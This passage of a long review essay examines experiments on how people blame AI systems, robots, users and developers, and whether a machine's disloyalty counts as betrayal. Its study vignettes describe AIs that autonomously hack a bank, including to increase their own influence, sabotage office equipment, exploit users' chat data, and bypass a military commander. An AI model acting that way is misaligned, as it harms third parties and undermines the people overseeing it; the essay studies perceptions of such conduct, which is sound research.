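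Hidalgo and colleagues summarize their results by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In their statistical models, judgments of machines depend mainly on how much harm people see. Harm affects judgments of humans more when it seems intended. People also tended to see either a lot of intention or very little in a human's action, while their ratings of a machine's intention clustered around a single level. This would explain why people excused a human driver more than a self-driving car after a clear accident, but excused machines more than humans when the act looked deliberate.

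The principle fits the miner case fairly well. If only the outcome matters, one death is better than four and the robot should switch the train. It fits the potato robot case badly, because people's blame of Jarvis depended far more on what it knew than on the outcome. The researchers don't claim that the principle holds everywhere, and a robot described as knowing exactly what it is doing may be an exception.

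The book's summary gives no general finding for loyalty comparable to those for harm and fairness. The most relevant scenario is the improper use of a national flag, which people judged more harshly when a human did it. The same was true of plagiarism. Disrespecting a flag can offend people's loyalty to their country, but it doesn't betray someone who relied on the offender, so the flag result is weak evidence of how people would judge a companion robot that passes on a secret.

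### Different norms or different excuses

The first study concluded that people apply different norms to robots and humans, and expect robots to sacrifice one person to save others. The evidence for this has since weakened. Komatsu and colleagues mention unpublished replications in which Americans applied indistinguishable norms to robots and humans, and their own American participants did the same. In their published chapter, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), Malle and Scheutz now hold that people impose the same norms on both but accept justifications for humans that they don't accept for machines.

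On this view, participants can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to send a train into someone. They understand why the repairman froze, so they blame him less. They can't imagine the robot's experience, or they doubt it has any, so they see its inaction as simply a failure to save four people. The difference in blame would then come from sympathy for the human, not necessarily from any special demand on the robot.

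Komatsu and colleagues support this with results from participants who had said that intervening was permissible, whether for a robot or a human, and then read that the agent did nothing. They still blamed the robot about 17 points more than the human. This difference was larger than in the whole sample and nearly the same in both countries.

An action can be permissible without being required. Participants could think that both the human and the robot are allowed to switch the train but only the robot is obliged to, which would give them good reason to blame the robot more for refraining. A yes-or-no question about permissibility can't detect this difference. In the missile study, participants were also asked what the agent should do, and they gave the same answer for humans and machines. This is better evidence for a shared norm, although it comes from a military setting in which most people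 favoured the strike. Norms may still differ in Japan, where participants were more willing to permit the sacrifice by a robot in both experiments.

The excuse account also explains only part of the table. Sympathy for a repairman who can't bring himself to act would lower his blame for refraining, but it doesn't explain why, in 2016, people blamed the robot so much less than the human for acting. People might expect machines to decide by counting lives, which is again a difference in norms, or they might be reluctant to see a machine as a killer.

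The drawings from 2016 are inconclusive. People may excuse a humanoid robot's inaction because its human shape makes its feelings easier to imagine. That would fit the results for the humanoid but not for the stationary AI, whose experience should be the hardest to imagine.

Researchers could test the two explanations by asking participants whether each agent is *required* to divert the train, and by varying the agents' excuses. For example, the robot could say it wasn't sure the side rail would stop the train. If people then blamed it no more than a human who gave the same reason, the lack of an excuse would be the likely cause of the extra blame. If they still blamed the robot more, and also said that a robot must save the larger number, different norms would be the better explanation.

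## How blame is divided between an AI, its user and its developer

Unlike the repair robot in the mine, which acts alone, a real AI system has a user who gave it a task and a company that built it, and blaming the machine may let these people escape blame. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center's priority list for Covid vaccinations included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, although it included some administrators and people working remotely. Joo recounts in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that the hospital's leaders apologized and pointed to "very complex algorithms". Some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks" while holding signs that read "We don't trust them", so they seem to have blamed both the algorithm and the leaders.

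Philosophers discuss a related problem, the responsibility gap, which Andreas Matthias described in 2004. Aristotle held that people are responsible only for what they do freely and with understanding. A system that acts by itself is partly outside its user's control, and one that keeps learning may do things that neither its user nor its maker could foresee. The humans then seem to have an excuse, and the machine doesn't understand what it did, so perhaps nobody deserves the blame. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reviews the replies. Some philosophers want designers and supervisors to take responsibility for whatever their systems do. Others would hold the system responsible, as the law does with companies. A few doubt that there is a gap, because they think moral institutions adapt to new technology.

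A survey can't settle whether anyone deserves blame, because participants may be mistaken to blame anyone at all. Surveys can test the more practical worry that people who blame a machine more will blame the humans less. A proper test has to make the machine seem more blameworthy while leaving what the humans did unchanged, and few experiments do both.

### A request for money and a hacked bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments that used variations of one story. Henry Brown, an ordinary user, asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself that the best way is to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. British and American participants rated Henry and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each caused the loss, how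 much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without Henry, and without the AI.

The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so a participant could blame both the AI and Henry fully. In the first experiment, 50 people rated the AI's blame at 78.4 on average and Henry's at 45. They also saw the AI as more of a cause (80.4 against 42.2) and better able to foresee the loss (67.9 against 38.1). Of their explanations, 26% mentioned intent or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% the breaking of a norm.

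The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. In the low-agency version, Henry tells the AI to get the money by infiltrating the bank's accounts, and the AI finds the security flaws and transfers the funds. The medium version adds to the original story only that Henry wanted the money for a political campaign. In the high version, Henry mentions his campaign and his need for funds but requests nothing, and the AI hacks the bank after concluding that money would increase its own influence. The low version is misuse, and the other two are misalignment.

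The table gives the mean blame in this experiment and in two later ones, which add a developer or divide the AI into two parts.

| Version of the story | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Henry orders the hack | 87 | 47 | – |
| Medium: Henry asks for money, the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| High: the AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | – |
| Low, with a developer | 88 | 49 | 78 |
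| Medium, with a developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Low, with the AI divided | 93 | 48 (language model), 50 (tool) | – |
| Medium, with the AI divided | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (tool) | – |

When the AI chose the means, its blame rose by about 26 points and Henry's fell by about 37. Letting it choose the goal as well did not significantly change either figure. Just over 50 people read each version, so the study could have missed a true difference of about ten points in the AI's blame, but not another rise of 26. People apparently cared much more about who decided to commit the crime than about whether the AI had also chosen the goal of getting money.

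Some of Henry's 37 points may be due to the word "malicious", which only the low version uses to describe him. His 49 in the high version is also strange, because he only talked about his plans, yet he got as much blame as when he asked for money. The standard deviation was 35, so opinions were very divided. Some readers may have suspected him of dropping a hint, and others may have chosen the middle of the scale because they weren't sure. The differences between versions are more informative than the absolute levels.

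The wording also presents the AI as an agent. In the medium version, the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the bank. People might blame the AI less if the story described the same events as a program's output, with Henry or the company as the subject of each sentence. These experiments don't separate the effect of what the AI did from the effect of how the story describes it.

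### The same act by a human and by an AI

In the first experiment, the AI had committed a crime and Henry had made a vague request, so the result doesn't show that people hold AI systems to a harsher standard than humans. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in their third experiment. Either a "rogue" AI tells Henry to hack the accounts and he does it, or the AI tells him only to generate money quickly and he decides to hack them himself. Combining these results with those of the second experiment gives the mean blame for a human and an AI in each role.

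| What the human or AI did | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out the order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Decided to hack after a request for money | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every role, by 20 to 40 points, which agrees with Stuart and Kneer's results for the potato robot. In the first experiment, they blamed the AI more than Henry because it had done something worse. When Henry did the same thing, his blame rating was 94.

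The gap is widest for carrying out an order. In an earlier experiment by Vanessa Cheung, Lagnado and a colleague, humans both gave and carried out the order, and participants generally saw the person who carried it out as more of a cause than the person who gave it. In the later experiment, an AI carried out Henry's order, and participants saw Henry as more of a cause than the AI (82 against 62). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI is less free than a human to refuse an order, though they didn't measure how much control people thought the AI had. Participants still partly blamed the AI for obeying, giving it 47 for blame.

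Each row compares two separately recruited samples, with average ages of about 38 and 45, rather than randomly assigned groups. Differences between the samples seem unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points or more in all four rows. The preprint's text and tables also differ by a point or two in places, which is too little to affect the pattern.

### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

In the fourth experiment, the company that developed the AI is also at fault. In the low version, the company found during security tests that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the medium version, it failed to test the system properly. Henry is also a little more careless in this version, because he leaves the AI running while he goes grocery shopping.

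In the medium version, participants blamed the developer most, even though the AI had chosen the crime. The preprint's detailed tables show blame of 82 for the developer and 68 for the AI, a significant difference (*p* = 0.004). The preprint's discussion contradicts these tables by describing the AI as significantly more blameworthy in this version, and its results paragraph for this experiment repeats the next experiment's text.

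Carro and Lagnado regard this as evidence against the responsibility gap. It does show that people can blame an AI heavily and its developer even more. But the AI's choice may still have reduced the developer's blame, because the company's conduct also changed between versions. Releasing a system known to be dangerous is arguably worse than failing to test it, yet the developer got about the same blame for both (78 and 82). A cleaner test would keep the company's failure the same and vary only what the AI decided.

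They also argue that bringing in the developer took blame off Henry but not off the AI. In the medium version, Henry's mean blame fell from 50 to 36 (*p* = 0.044), while the AI's fell from 74 to 68, which could be chance. But when the two drops were compared directly, Henry's was not significantly larger. The story with the developer also leaves out the political campaign. The first experiment's story left it out too, and Henry's mean there was 45, only 9 points higher than with the developer, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* of about 0.17).

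The developer's presence had a clearer effect on what people thought would have happened without Henry. They rated the likelihood of the loss without him at 24 in the low version without a developer and at 59 with the reckless developer, presumably because another criminal would sooner or later have used a system available to millions of people. They blamed Henry just as much as before, so the likelihood that someone else would have ordered the bank robbery apparently didn't reduce his blame.

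The fifth experiment divides the AI into a language model, which interprets Henry's request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. When Henry ordered the hack, participants blamed the two parts about equally. When he only asked for money, they blamed the tool more than the language model (79 against 70, *p* = 0.039), although in the story the model directed the tool to hack the accounts. This doesn't fit the idea that blame goes to whoever decided on the crime. Perhaps being closest to the harm matters more when both candidates for blame are software. The word "autonomously", which the story uses to describe how the tool acted, may also have misled participants about which part made the decision.

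Henry's blame fell to 28 in this version, 17 points lower than in the first experiment, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado think that people spread responsibility over more parties when the AI has parts. They also report that dividing the AI lowered its causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating of the language model alone. The comparison they describe uses the average of the two parts, which is about 73.5, and the reported test doesn't establish that smaller drop.

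### Eight meanings of "responsible"

"Blame" is only one of the things people may mean when they hold an AI responsible. Lima and colleagues distinguished eight, using decisions about whether to release a defendant on bail:

- obligation: the agent should make sure that something happens, for example that the defendant's rights are protected
- task: doing so is the agent's job
- authority: the agent is in charge of it
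- power: the agent has the necessary skills
- answerability: the agent should justify its advice or decision
- cause: the decision led to the outcome
- blame or praise: the agent deserves one or the other for the outcome
- liability: the agent should compensate those harmed

The researchers took 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, where courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In one study, 200 Americans evaluated human and AI advisers to a judge. In another, 194 evaluated humans and AIs that made the decision themselves. Each participant saw four cases with a human and four with an AI, and rated how much they agreed with statements about each one, on a scale from −3 to 3.

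Participants rated the human higher than the AI on obligation, task, authority and power, but rated the two similarly on cause, blame and liability. Both got their highest ratings on answerability, and participants wanted an AI that decides about bail to justify its decisions as much as they wanted a human judge to. They praised human decision-makers considerably more than AI ones.

Humans and AIs received similar blame, but neither received much. Ratings for blame and liability were the lowest, below those for cause and praise, which were close to neutral. Participants apparently leaned towards thinking that neither deserved blame, perhaps because a released defendant decides for himself whether to commit another crime. Participants also judged humans and AIs in turn, so some may have given similar ratings to be consistent.

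Lima and colleagues explain the equal blame with a theory by Malle and others, in which people first ask whether an agent caused the harm. But in the same theory, when harm is unintended, people then ask whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Participants thought the AI had less of a duty and less ability, so according to the theory they should have blamed it less. Either they didn't consider those questions when assigning blame, or the blame ratings were too low to show a difference.

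People were less willing to put an AI than a human in charge of a defendant's rights, but they blamed the two about equally when things went wrong. This makes the responsibility gap more concrete.

### Names, hobbies and the word "AI"

Joo came closest to properly testing the scapegoating worry, by changing how much of a mind an AI seemed to have. In the second of three studies, some participants read about a program that either decided the order of vaccinations at a university or censored news. Others read the same story about an AI called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and coffee, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. The description raised the mean rating of the AI's mind from 2.31 to 3.03 on a seven-point scale. People still saw little mind in it, but they blamed it about two-thirds of a point more. They didn't blame the programmers, the company or the government significantly less,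 and if anything blamed them slightly more.

The other two studies did find a shift away from the company. In the first, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo program that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and divided responsibility between the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of mind that people perceived in the AI was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company. In the third, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. Those who read that the AI was called Tony, played the guitar and could make intentional decisions gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

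In both of these studies, however, the shares had to add up to 100%, so raising the AI's share automatically lowered someone else's. The third study also has weak results. Joo reports *p* values of 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company, but these come from one-sided tests, and the usual two-sided tests would give nearly 0.09 for each. A one-sided test is defensible for the AI, because Joo had predicted that its share would rise, but Joo had not predicted which of the humans would benefit. The AI got a smaller share than the company throughout, even when it played the guitar.

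People can hold a machine responsible even when it isn't presented as humanlike. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) described a driver whose car has a warning system, either "AI-powered" or an ordinary non-AI device. In their main study, 746 people rated the responsibility of the driver and the AI assistant on a scale from −100 to 100. When the car crashed, the assistant's rating was 47 points higher if it was switched on than if it was off, and the driver's was 28 points lower. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or only made the steering wheel vibrate. The same participants agreed strongly that the assistant was a tool.

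In a follow-up with 194 people, the researchers removed the AI label. Switching the device on changed how responsible people held it for a crash by only 14 points, compared with 47 for the AI. The researchers' main analysis treats the 14-point change as no effect, and the difference between the two results is large enough to take seriously. The two devices do much the same job, so the word "AI" seems to make people treat a tool as something that can share responsibility.

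Longin and colleagues add that the driver is held less responsible only when the device is an AI, but this is less certain. The driver's responsibility fell by 28 points with the AI and changed by 17 with the ordinary device, and the confidence intervals (17 to 38, and 6 to 29) overlap considerably. Some drivers may be held less responsible when they have any warning system at all.

People gave the AI assistant much more credit than blame. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the assistant's responsibility 86 points higher than when the car crashed, and about equal to the driver's. Longin and colleagues call this an outcome bias and connect it with Stuart and Kneer's finding that a robot got less blame when people fell ill. A simpler explanation may be that the assistant's warning contributes to the good outcome if it helps the driver brake, but contributes nothing to the crash if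 the driver fails to act on it.

### Why some studies find more blame for the AI and others less

Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people held self-driving cars, recommendation systems and AI systems used in everyday collaboration more responsible than the humans involved. They also cite a study on mental health care that found little difference, and Stuart and Kneer's study, in which people blamed the robot less. Findings differ even for cars. In a paper that Longin and colleagues cite, Edmond Awad and colleagues found that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes.

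Much of this disagreement comes from what researchers compare. Some ask about a human and an AI who do different things in the same story, as in the original story about Henry. The answers then depend mostly on who did the worse thing or had more control. Others give a human and an AI the same role in separate stories, which shows whether people judge them differently. The two comparisons gave opposite results for the bank story, where people blamed the AI more than its user but less than a human who made the same decision.

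How much people blame an AI also depends on which person or company it is compared with. Studies reviewed in *The AI Double Standard* found that people blame service robots less than the firms that use them, and Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer more than the AI. People are much less inclined to blame a lone driver in a self-driving car, particularly if he had no chance to steer. Research that compares an AI only with its user may therefore make it seem that people blame machines heavily, when they would rather have blamed a company that the story left out.

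Participants also usually judge strangers. Joo cites work by Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian in which people held an AI responsible for their own transgressions but not for other people's. If that pattern holds generally, vignettes about Henry underestimate how readily people in his position will blame the AI.

Summaries of results can add to the confusion. *The AI Double Standard* reports that people in its first study judged a chatbot more harshly than a human assistant for the same misdeed, but the misdeed worsened the human's rating more.

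### One AI's misdeed and everyone else's AI

Blame may also spread to AI systems that had nothing to do with the harm. *The AI Double Standard* tested this in experiments using a story about an assistant that deliberately installs malicious software on office equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. Its colleagues can't do their work and get into trouble for it. In the comparison story, the assistant installs ordinary software and nothing happens.

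In the first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely other assistants were to do various wrong things. The sabotage raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly.

In the second experiment, the assistant was called Ezal, a name people found neither very human nor very machine-like, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, its sabotage raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was a human, the rating for humans rose only from 4.05 to 4.15. This time the difference was significant. People also became less inclined to think that AIs deserve moral concern, while their concern for humans didn't fall significantly.

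The researchers suggest that people see AIs as largely alike and humans as varied. They cite a similar finding by Chiara Longoni and colleagues that involved mistakes rather than wrongdoing. An algorithm's mistake about welfare payments lowered people's opinion of other algorithms more than a human official's mistake lowered their opinion of other officials.

Trusting other AI systems less after one fails need not be prejudice. People have met thousands of other people, so one more saboteur barely changes their view of humans in general, whereas many participants had little experience of AI systems to weigh against the story. Different products may also run on the same underlying model, in which case a fault in one is a reason to suspect the others. Whether or not this reaction is fair, a developer with a sound product loses some trust because of another company's failure.

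Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to do wrong (3.61) than humans in general (4.15 after reading about the human's sabotage, and 4.05 without it). The "double standard" therefore doesn't mean that they ended up thinking worse of AIs than of people.

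## Whether a disloyal act by a machine is called betrayal

The clients of the hacked bank could blame the AI without ever having dealt with it, but to say it betrayed them, they would need an earlier relationship with it. If the AI had been the bank's own assistant and had looked after their savings for years, it would at least make sense to speak of betrayal.

### Trust, reliance and being let down

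Trust is one such tie. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, let alone betrayed them. They relied on his habits, whereas trusting someone means relying on their good will. People often do both. A customer can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him not to want his customers harmed.

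For Baier, trusting someone usually means letting them look after something one cares about, with some discretion over how to do it. People can abuse this discretion without malice. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good his intentions.

Betrayal also seems to require that the person could have acted otherwise. If a friend promises to drive someone home from hospital and has an accident on the way, the patient is stranded but not betrayed. Trust in a particular person may not be necessary, though. A soldier who sells his army's plans betrays his fellow citizens, even those who have never heard of him, because he belongs to the same country. So betrayal requires trust or membership, a breach, and someone who could have acted otherwise.

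To "betray" can also mean to reveal, without any disloyalty, as when shaking hands betray nervousness. A person who says a chatbot "betrayed" a user's secret may mean only that it revealed the secret, so a researcher who counts the word in people's complaints has to check which sense they meant.

Several writers deny that a machine can meet the conditions for betrayal. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies Baier's account to AI systems and argues that they have no good will towards us and no motive to act in our interests. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues hold in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) that a robot can disappoint people by malfunctioning, or because they overestimated it, but cannot, strictly speaking, betray them. They say that betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm, and they credit Baier with distinguishing betrayal from disappointment.

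*Trust and Antitrust* describes trust as accepting that another person might show ill will or merely lack good will. Someone who gives away a friend's secret to seem interesting has betrayed the friend without wanting to hurt anyone. On this account, a robot could betray someone without being hostile, but only if it were capable of good will.

People may use the word "betrayal" whether or not the philosophers are right. According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), we can feel betrayed when trust fails but not when reliance fails, because we attribute intent only to those we trust. On this account, a user who attributes intentions to a chatbot can feel betrayed by it even if it has none. Wacquez and colleagues also accept that people project norms onto robots and can react to a breach much as they would if a person had committed it.

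*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that people often say "trust" when they mean reliance on a system to do what it should, so "I trusted it" does not by itself show that a user thinks the machine betrayed her. The paper adds that every interaction with a machine also involves the humans who developed it, who may or may not be trustworthy. A user who says her assistant betrayed her may therefore mean that the company did.

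### Loyalty as a moral category

The main experiments on disloyal machines use categories from moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgments by a small number of basic concerns. One is loyalty, whose violation is called betrayal. Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, define a violation of loyalty as betraying another or ignoring one's responsibility to a group. Authority is a separate concern, violated by subversion. For example, an employee violates loyalty by selling designs to a competitor and authority by walking away while the boss is talking.

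The loyalty category covers more acts than the word "betrayal" does. A cheerleader who boos her own team is disloyal, but many people would hesitate to say that she had betrayed it. A participant who classifies an act under loyalty has therefore not necessarily called it a betrayal.

### Three disloyal robots

Maninger and Shank adapted 18 one-sentence stories from a set by Clifford and colleagues, replacing the human wrongdoer with a robot, a program or another artificial agent. The stories covered six kinds of violation. Three were about loyalty:

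- A robotic mascot boos its school's team during a homecoming game.
- An American university's talking robot agrees with a foreign dictator's denunciation of the United States.
- An American-made robot tells foreigners that the United States is an evil force in the world.

Participants rated how wrong the behaviour was and how much they blamed the agent. They then chose from a list the kind of norm the behaviour violated, or answered that it wasn't morally wrong. In the first study, 135 people judged the machines, and the researchers compared their answers with those that Clifford and colleagues had collected about humans. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 281 people to read about either machines or humans, and rewrote the human stories to match the machine ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended violation.

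| Intended violation | Study 1, machine | Study 1, human | Study 2, machine | Study 2, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 57.0 | 73.8 | 64.7 | 69.0 |
| Unfairness | 66.7 | 91.9 | 71.4 | 76.6 |
| Betrayal | 35.6 | 67.0 | 44.1 | 49.0 |
| Subversion | 18.9 | 71.3 | 20.7 | 56.4 |
| Degradation | 38.5 | 70.4 | 42.6 | 50.3 |
| Oppression | 47.8 | 63.0 | 34.4 | 52.7 |

Across all six kinds in the second study, participants more often said that a machine than a human had done nothing wrong (21.9% against 17.7%) or had committed a different kind of wrong (28.1% against 21.6%).

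In the first study, participants were about half as likely to see a violation of loyalty when the agent was a machine as when it was a human. Most of the difference came from participants choosing another kind of wrong instead (41.5% for machines, 15.8% for humans). The share who saw nothing wrong was only slightly higher for machines (23.0% against 17.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. In the second study, the gap in choosing loyalty fell from 31 points to 5, and this smaller gap could also be due to chance. With about 140 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 points higher for machines to 17 points higher for humans.

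The gap narrowed mostly because the figure for humans fell by 18 points. Clifford and colleagues had kept a story only if at least 60% of people chose the intended violation, so the first study compared new machine stories with human stories selected for clarity. The second study's human stories had not been screened this way. One of them replaced the original Hollywood star who agrees with the dictator with a university's top professor, and 38.8% of participants saw nothing wrong with what he did. The second study is the fairer comparison, and it gives little reason to think that people are less willing to classify a disloyal act as a violation of loyalty when a machine commits it.

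Maninger and Shank distinguish wrongs that are bad because of their outcome, such as harm, from wrongs that breach a social obligation, such as betrayal, subversion and oppression. Machines rarely have such obligations. The researchers observe that a robot has a brand name on its casing and, instead of loyalty, firewalls, passwords and an owner. They therefore expected people to judge machines and humans differently for breaches of social obligation. In their second study, they found the difference for subversion and oppression but not for betrayal.

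The particular stories may explain this. A mascot exists to support its team, so booing the team goes against its role whether the mascot is a student or a robot. In one of the subversion stories, a robot turns its back and moves away while its user questions its work, which readers can easily take for a navigation fault. Most categories have only two or three stories, so it is hard to tell whether the results reflect a difference between loyalty and authority or details of the stories like these.

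None of the three loyalty stories includes anyone who had trusted the robot with something. They are about membership, and a robot that was merely made in America is a member only in a rather weak sense. The misused flag in the scenarios by Hidalgo and colleagues also concerns membership rather than trust. Economic games in which one player hands money to another, who may keep it, come closer to Baier's sense of trust.

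### How much blame the disloyal machine gets

In the second study, participants blamed machines much less than humans, with means of 2.34 and 3.88 on a five-point scale across all the stories. They also judged machines less able to change the outcome, and less often judged their actions intentional (44.2% against 81.7% for humans). Both judgments matter for betrayal, because betraying someone requires being able to stay loyal and choosing not to.

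According to the paper's abstract, people base blame more on ability and intention when judging a machine than when judging a human, except in cases of harm. The detailed results don't support this. For betrayal, perceived ability affected blame less when the agent was a machine. Seeing the act as intentional raised blame by about the same amount for machines and humans, but fewer participants thought the robot had meant to be disloyal than thought so of the human.

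When Maninger and Shank controlled for judgments of wrongness, ability, intention, reasons and responsibility, they report that people blamed machines less than humans for betrayal but more for unfairness. They conclude that machines are partly shielded from blame for wrongs that depend on a relationship.

The table behind this conclusion lists 378 ratings for betrayal and 280 for unfairness, but the betrayal count can't be right, because only 281 people took part and each rated one betrayal story. Unfairness should have about 378, because the researchers had moved one of the oppression stories into that category. The result stands if only the two counts are in the wrong columns, but if the whole columns are swapped, people blamed machines more for betrayal rather than less. Finding out which happened would require reanalysing the data. The lower average blame for machines doesn't depend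 on this table.

### Loyalty and authority in ratings and brain activity

*Psychological and Brain Responses to Artificial Intelligence's Violation of Community Ethics* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2024) also compared loyalty with authority, using stories adapted from the same set. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 40 students at Shenzhen University with EEG, which measures electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. EEG can time a response to within a few thousandths of a second but can only roughly locate where in the brain it arises.

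Each student read about an AI or "somebody" and then saw two or three words that revealed what the agent did. Some acts were disloyal, some were subversive and some were merely odd, such as wearing a heavy coat on a hot afternoon. The students rated each act from 1 (totally immoral) to 5 (totally moral).

The students rated betrayals by humans at 1.50 and by AIs at 1.64. The difference is statistically reliable (*p* = 0.001) but small, and both ratings are close to the immoral end of the scale. They also judged subversion slightly less harshly when an AI committed it. He and colleagues report ratings of 1.68 for humans and 1.78 for AIs, but they also give 1.78 as the average for the two combined, which would put the AI rating at about 1.88. The students rated betrayal as worse than subversion for both humans and AIs.

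The first EEG wave reported, N1, is a dip that appears soon after the words and that researchers associate with early, automatic processing. It was larger for humans than for AIs when the act was a betrayal (−4.27 against −3.18 microvolts) or a subversion (−5.15 against −3.77), but not when the act was just odd. He and colleagues infer that a violation by an AI triggers a weaker moral intuition than one by a human.

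The N1 was no larger when an AI betrayed someone than when it did something odd (−3.61). This fits the idea that the students didn't at first register the AI's disloyalty as a moral matter, even though a few seconds later they rated it nearly as immoral as a human's. But the N1 also reflects general attention. The students knew before each block of stories whether it would be about humans or AIs, and because the odd acts came in separate blocks, they could soon tell whether to expect immoral ones. They may therefore have paid closer attention to the immoral humans.

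A later wave, P2, was larger for betrayals than for subversions of authority, which the researchers take as a sign that people thought more about the details of a betrayal. P2 didn't differ detectably by whether a human or an AI had committed the act. If that interpretation is right, the students gave an AI's betrayal about as much further thought as a human's. However, P2 is no more specific to moral judgment than N1 is.

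The questionnaires showed that students who cared more about loyalty in daily life judged betrayals by both humans and AIs more harshly, while those who cared more about authority judged only human subversion more harshly. This suggests that people apply their standards of loyalty to machines more readily than their standards of authority, which matches the second study by Maninger and Shank. The finding is exploratory and comes from only 40 students, and the researchers note that none of the students had experienced such behaviour from an AI in real life.

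### Robots that keep faith as well as break it

The experiments described so far include only disloyal machines. In an earlier study that Maninger and Shank cite, Jaime Banks also had a robot give loyal answers. A robot or a woman, both called Ray, responded to one moral dilemma for each foundation. Ray's answers either upheld all the norms or violated them all. Banks showed videos of Ray to 402 people online and had 92 others talk to Ray in a laboratory.

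Online participants rated answers that upheld a norm as better than answers that violated it, for every moral foundation, and it made little difference whether Ray was a robot. Laboratory participants also preferred the answers that upheld a norm, except on loyalty, where they rated the loyal and disloyal answers about equally, whether the robot or the woman gave them. They also had more trouble recognizing what the loyalty dilemma was about than any of the others, so it may have been unclear. Banks asked how good Ray's behaviour was and how responsible Ray was for it, but not whether Ray had betrayed anyone.

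### What people say without a list

In later interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) let 28 people respond in their own words to made-up conversations with ChatGPT, one for each of seven kinds of violation. In the betrayal conversation, the AI uses everything a user has told it to give her a better answer, then reveals that it is also using the chat history to improve itself and increase profits, for "a broader agenda".

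Six people called the AI's behaviour in the betrayal conversation bad, six called it good and 15 had mixed feelings. Most people called its behaviour bad in five of the other conversations, including one in which it insults someone who has had a rough day. Some thought that the user in the betrayal conversation should have known better, and one person said, "I think the AI is being AI." People talked about consent and privacy, but nobody described the conversation in terms of loyalty.

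The same interviewees did, however, freely use the vocabulary of human relationships when discussing a conversation in which an AI bypasses a military commander and goes to his superiors. They talked of insubordination and of undermining him, and one called it "pretty much rebellion". That AI dismisses the commander's approval as "inconsequential", whereas the AI in the betrayal conversation breaks no promise and gives the user the answer she wanted. Many people also already expect software companies to use their data, which makes it hard to feel betrayed when it happens.

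The sample also leaned liberal, and how much people value loyalty tends to vary with their politics. Still, the interviews show that researchers can label a story "betrayal" when no reader sees it that way. A better test would have been a conversation in which the AI promised to keep a secret and then sold it.

### A traitor, or an act of a disloyal kind

The 44% of participants who put the robots' behaviour under loyalty may have meant that the robot betrayed its school or country, or only that booing one's own team is a disloyal act. Similarly, somebody can recognize an act as theft when a toddler walks out of a shop with a toy, without thinking that the toddler is a thief.

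Maninger and Shank's list can't separate these readings, because participants used it to say which norm the behaviour violated. They could have chosen loyalty whether they thought the robot was a traitor or thought the mascot's programmer had played a trick on the school. The study also let them name anything they blamed more than the machine, but the published results don't show how often readers of the betrayal stories named a programmer or a company.

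The weaker reading fits the results better. In the second study, the kind of agent made no detectable difference to how people classified the disloyal acts or how wrong they thought the acts were, but people blamed machines much less. They would answer this way if they judged the act by its type and didn't think the machine was fully answerable for it. The students in Shenzhen could likewise have applied their standards of loyalty to the AI's actions without thinking it owed anyone loyalty.

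Some participants probably meant more than this. Across all the stories, participants described the act as intentional in 44% of answers about machines, and people who saw a disloyal act as intentional blamed the machine more for it. Someone who thinks a robot belonged to the team, could have cheered, and chose to boo has accepted everything that betrayal by a member requires.

Researchers could test whether people call a robot's disloyal act betrayal by asking them to choose between "the robot betrayed the school", "the people who programmed it betrayed the school" and "it was a disloyal thing for a mascot to do, but nobody betrayed anyone". They could also vary whether somebody had confided in the robot and whether it could have kept the secret. If people said "betrayed" only when both were true, they would be using the word for machines much as they do for humans. They would probably mean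 little more than that the secret got out if they used it just as readily for a robot whose memory had been hacked.

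## Whether a breach of trust by a machine feels like one by a person

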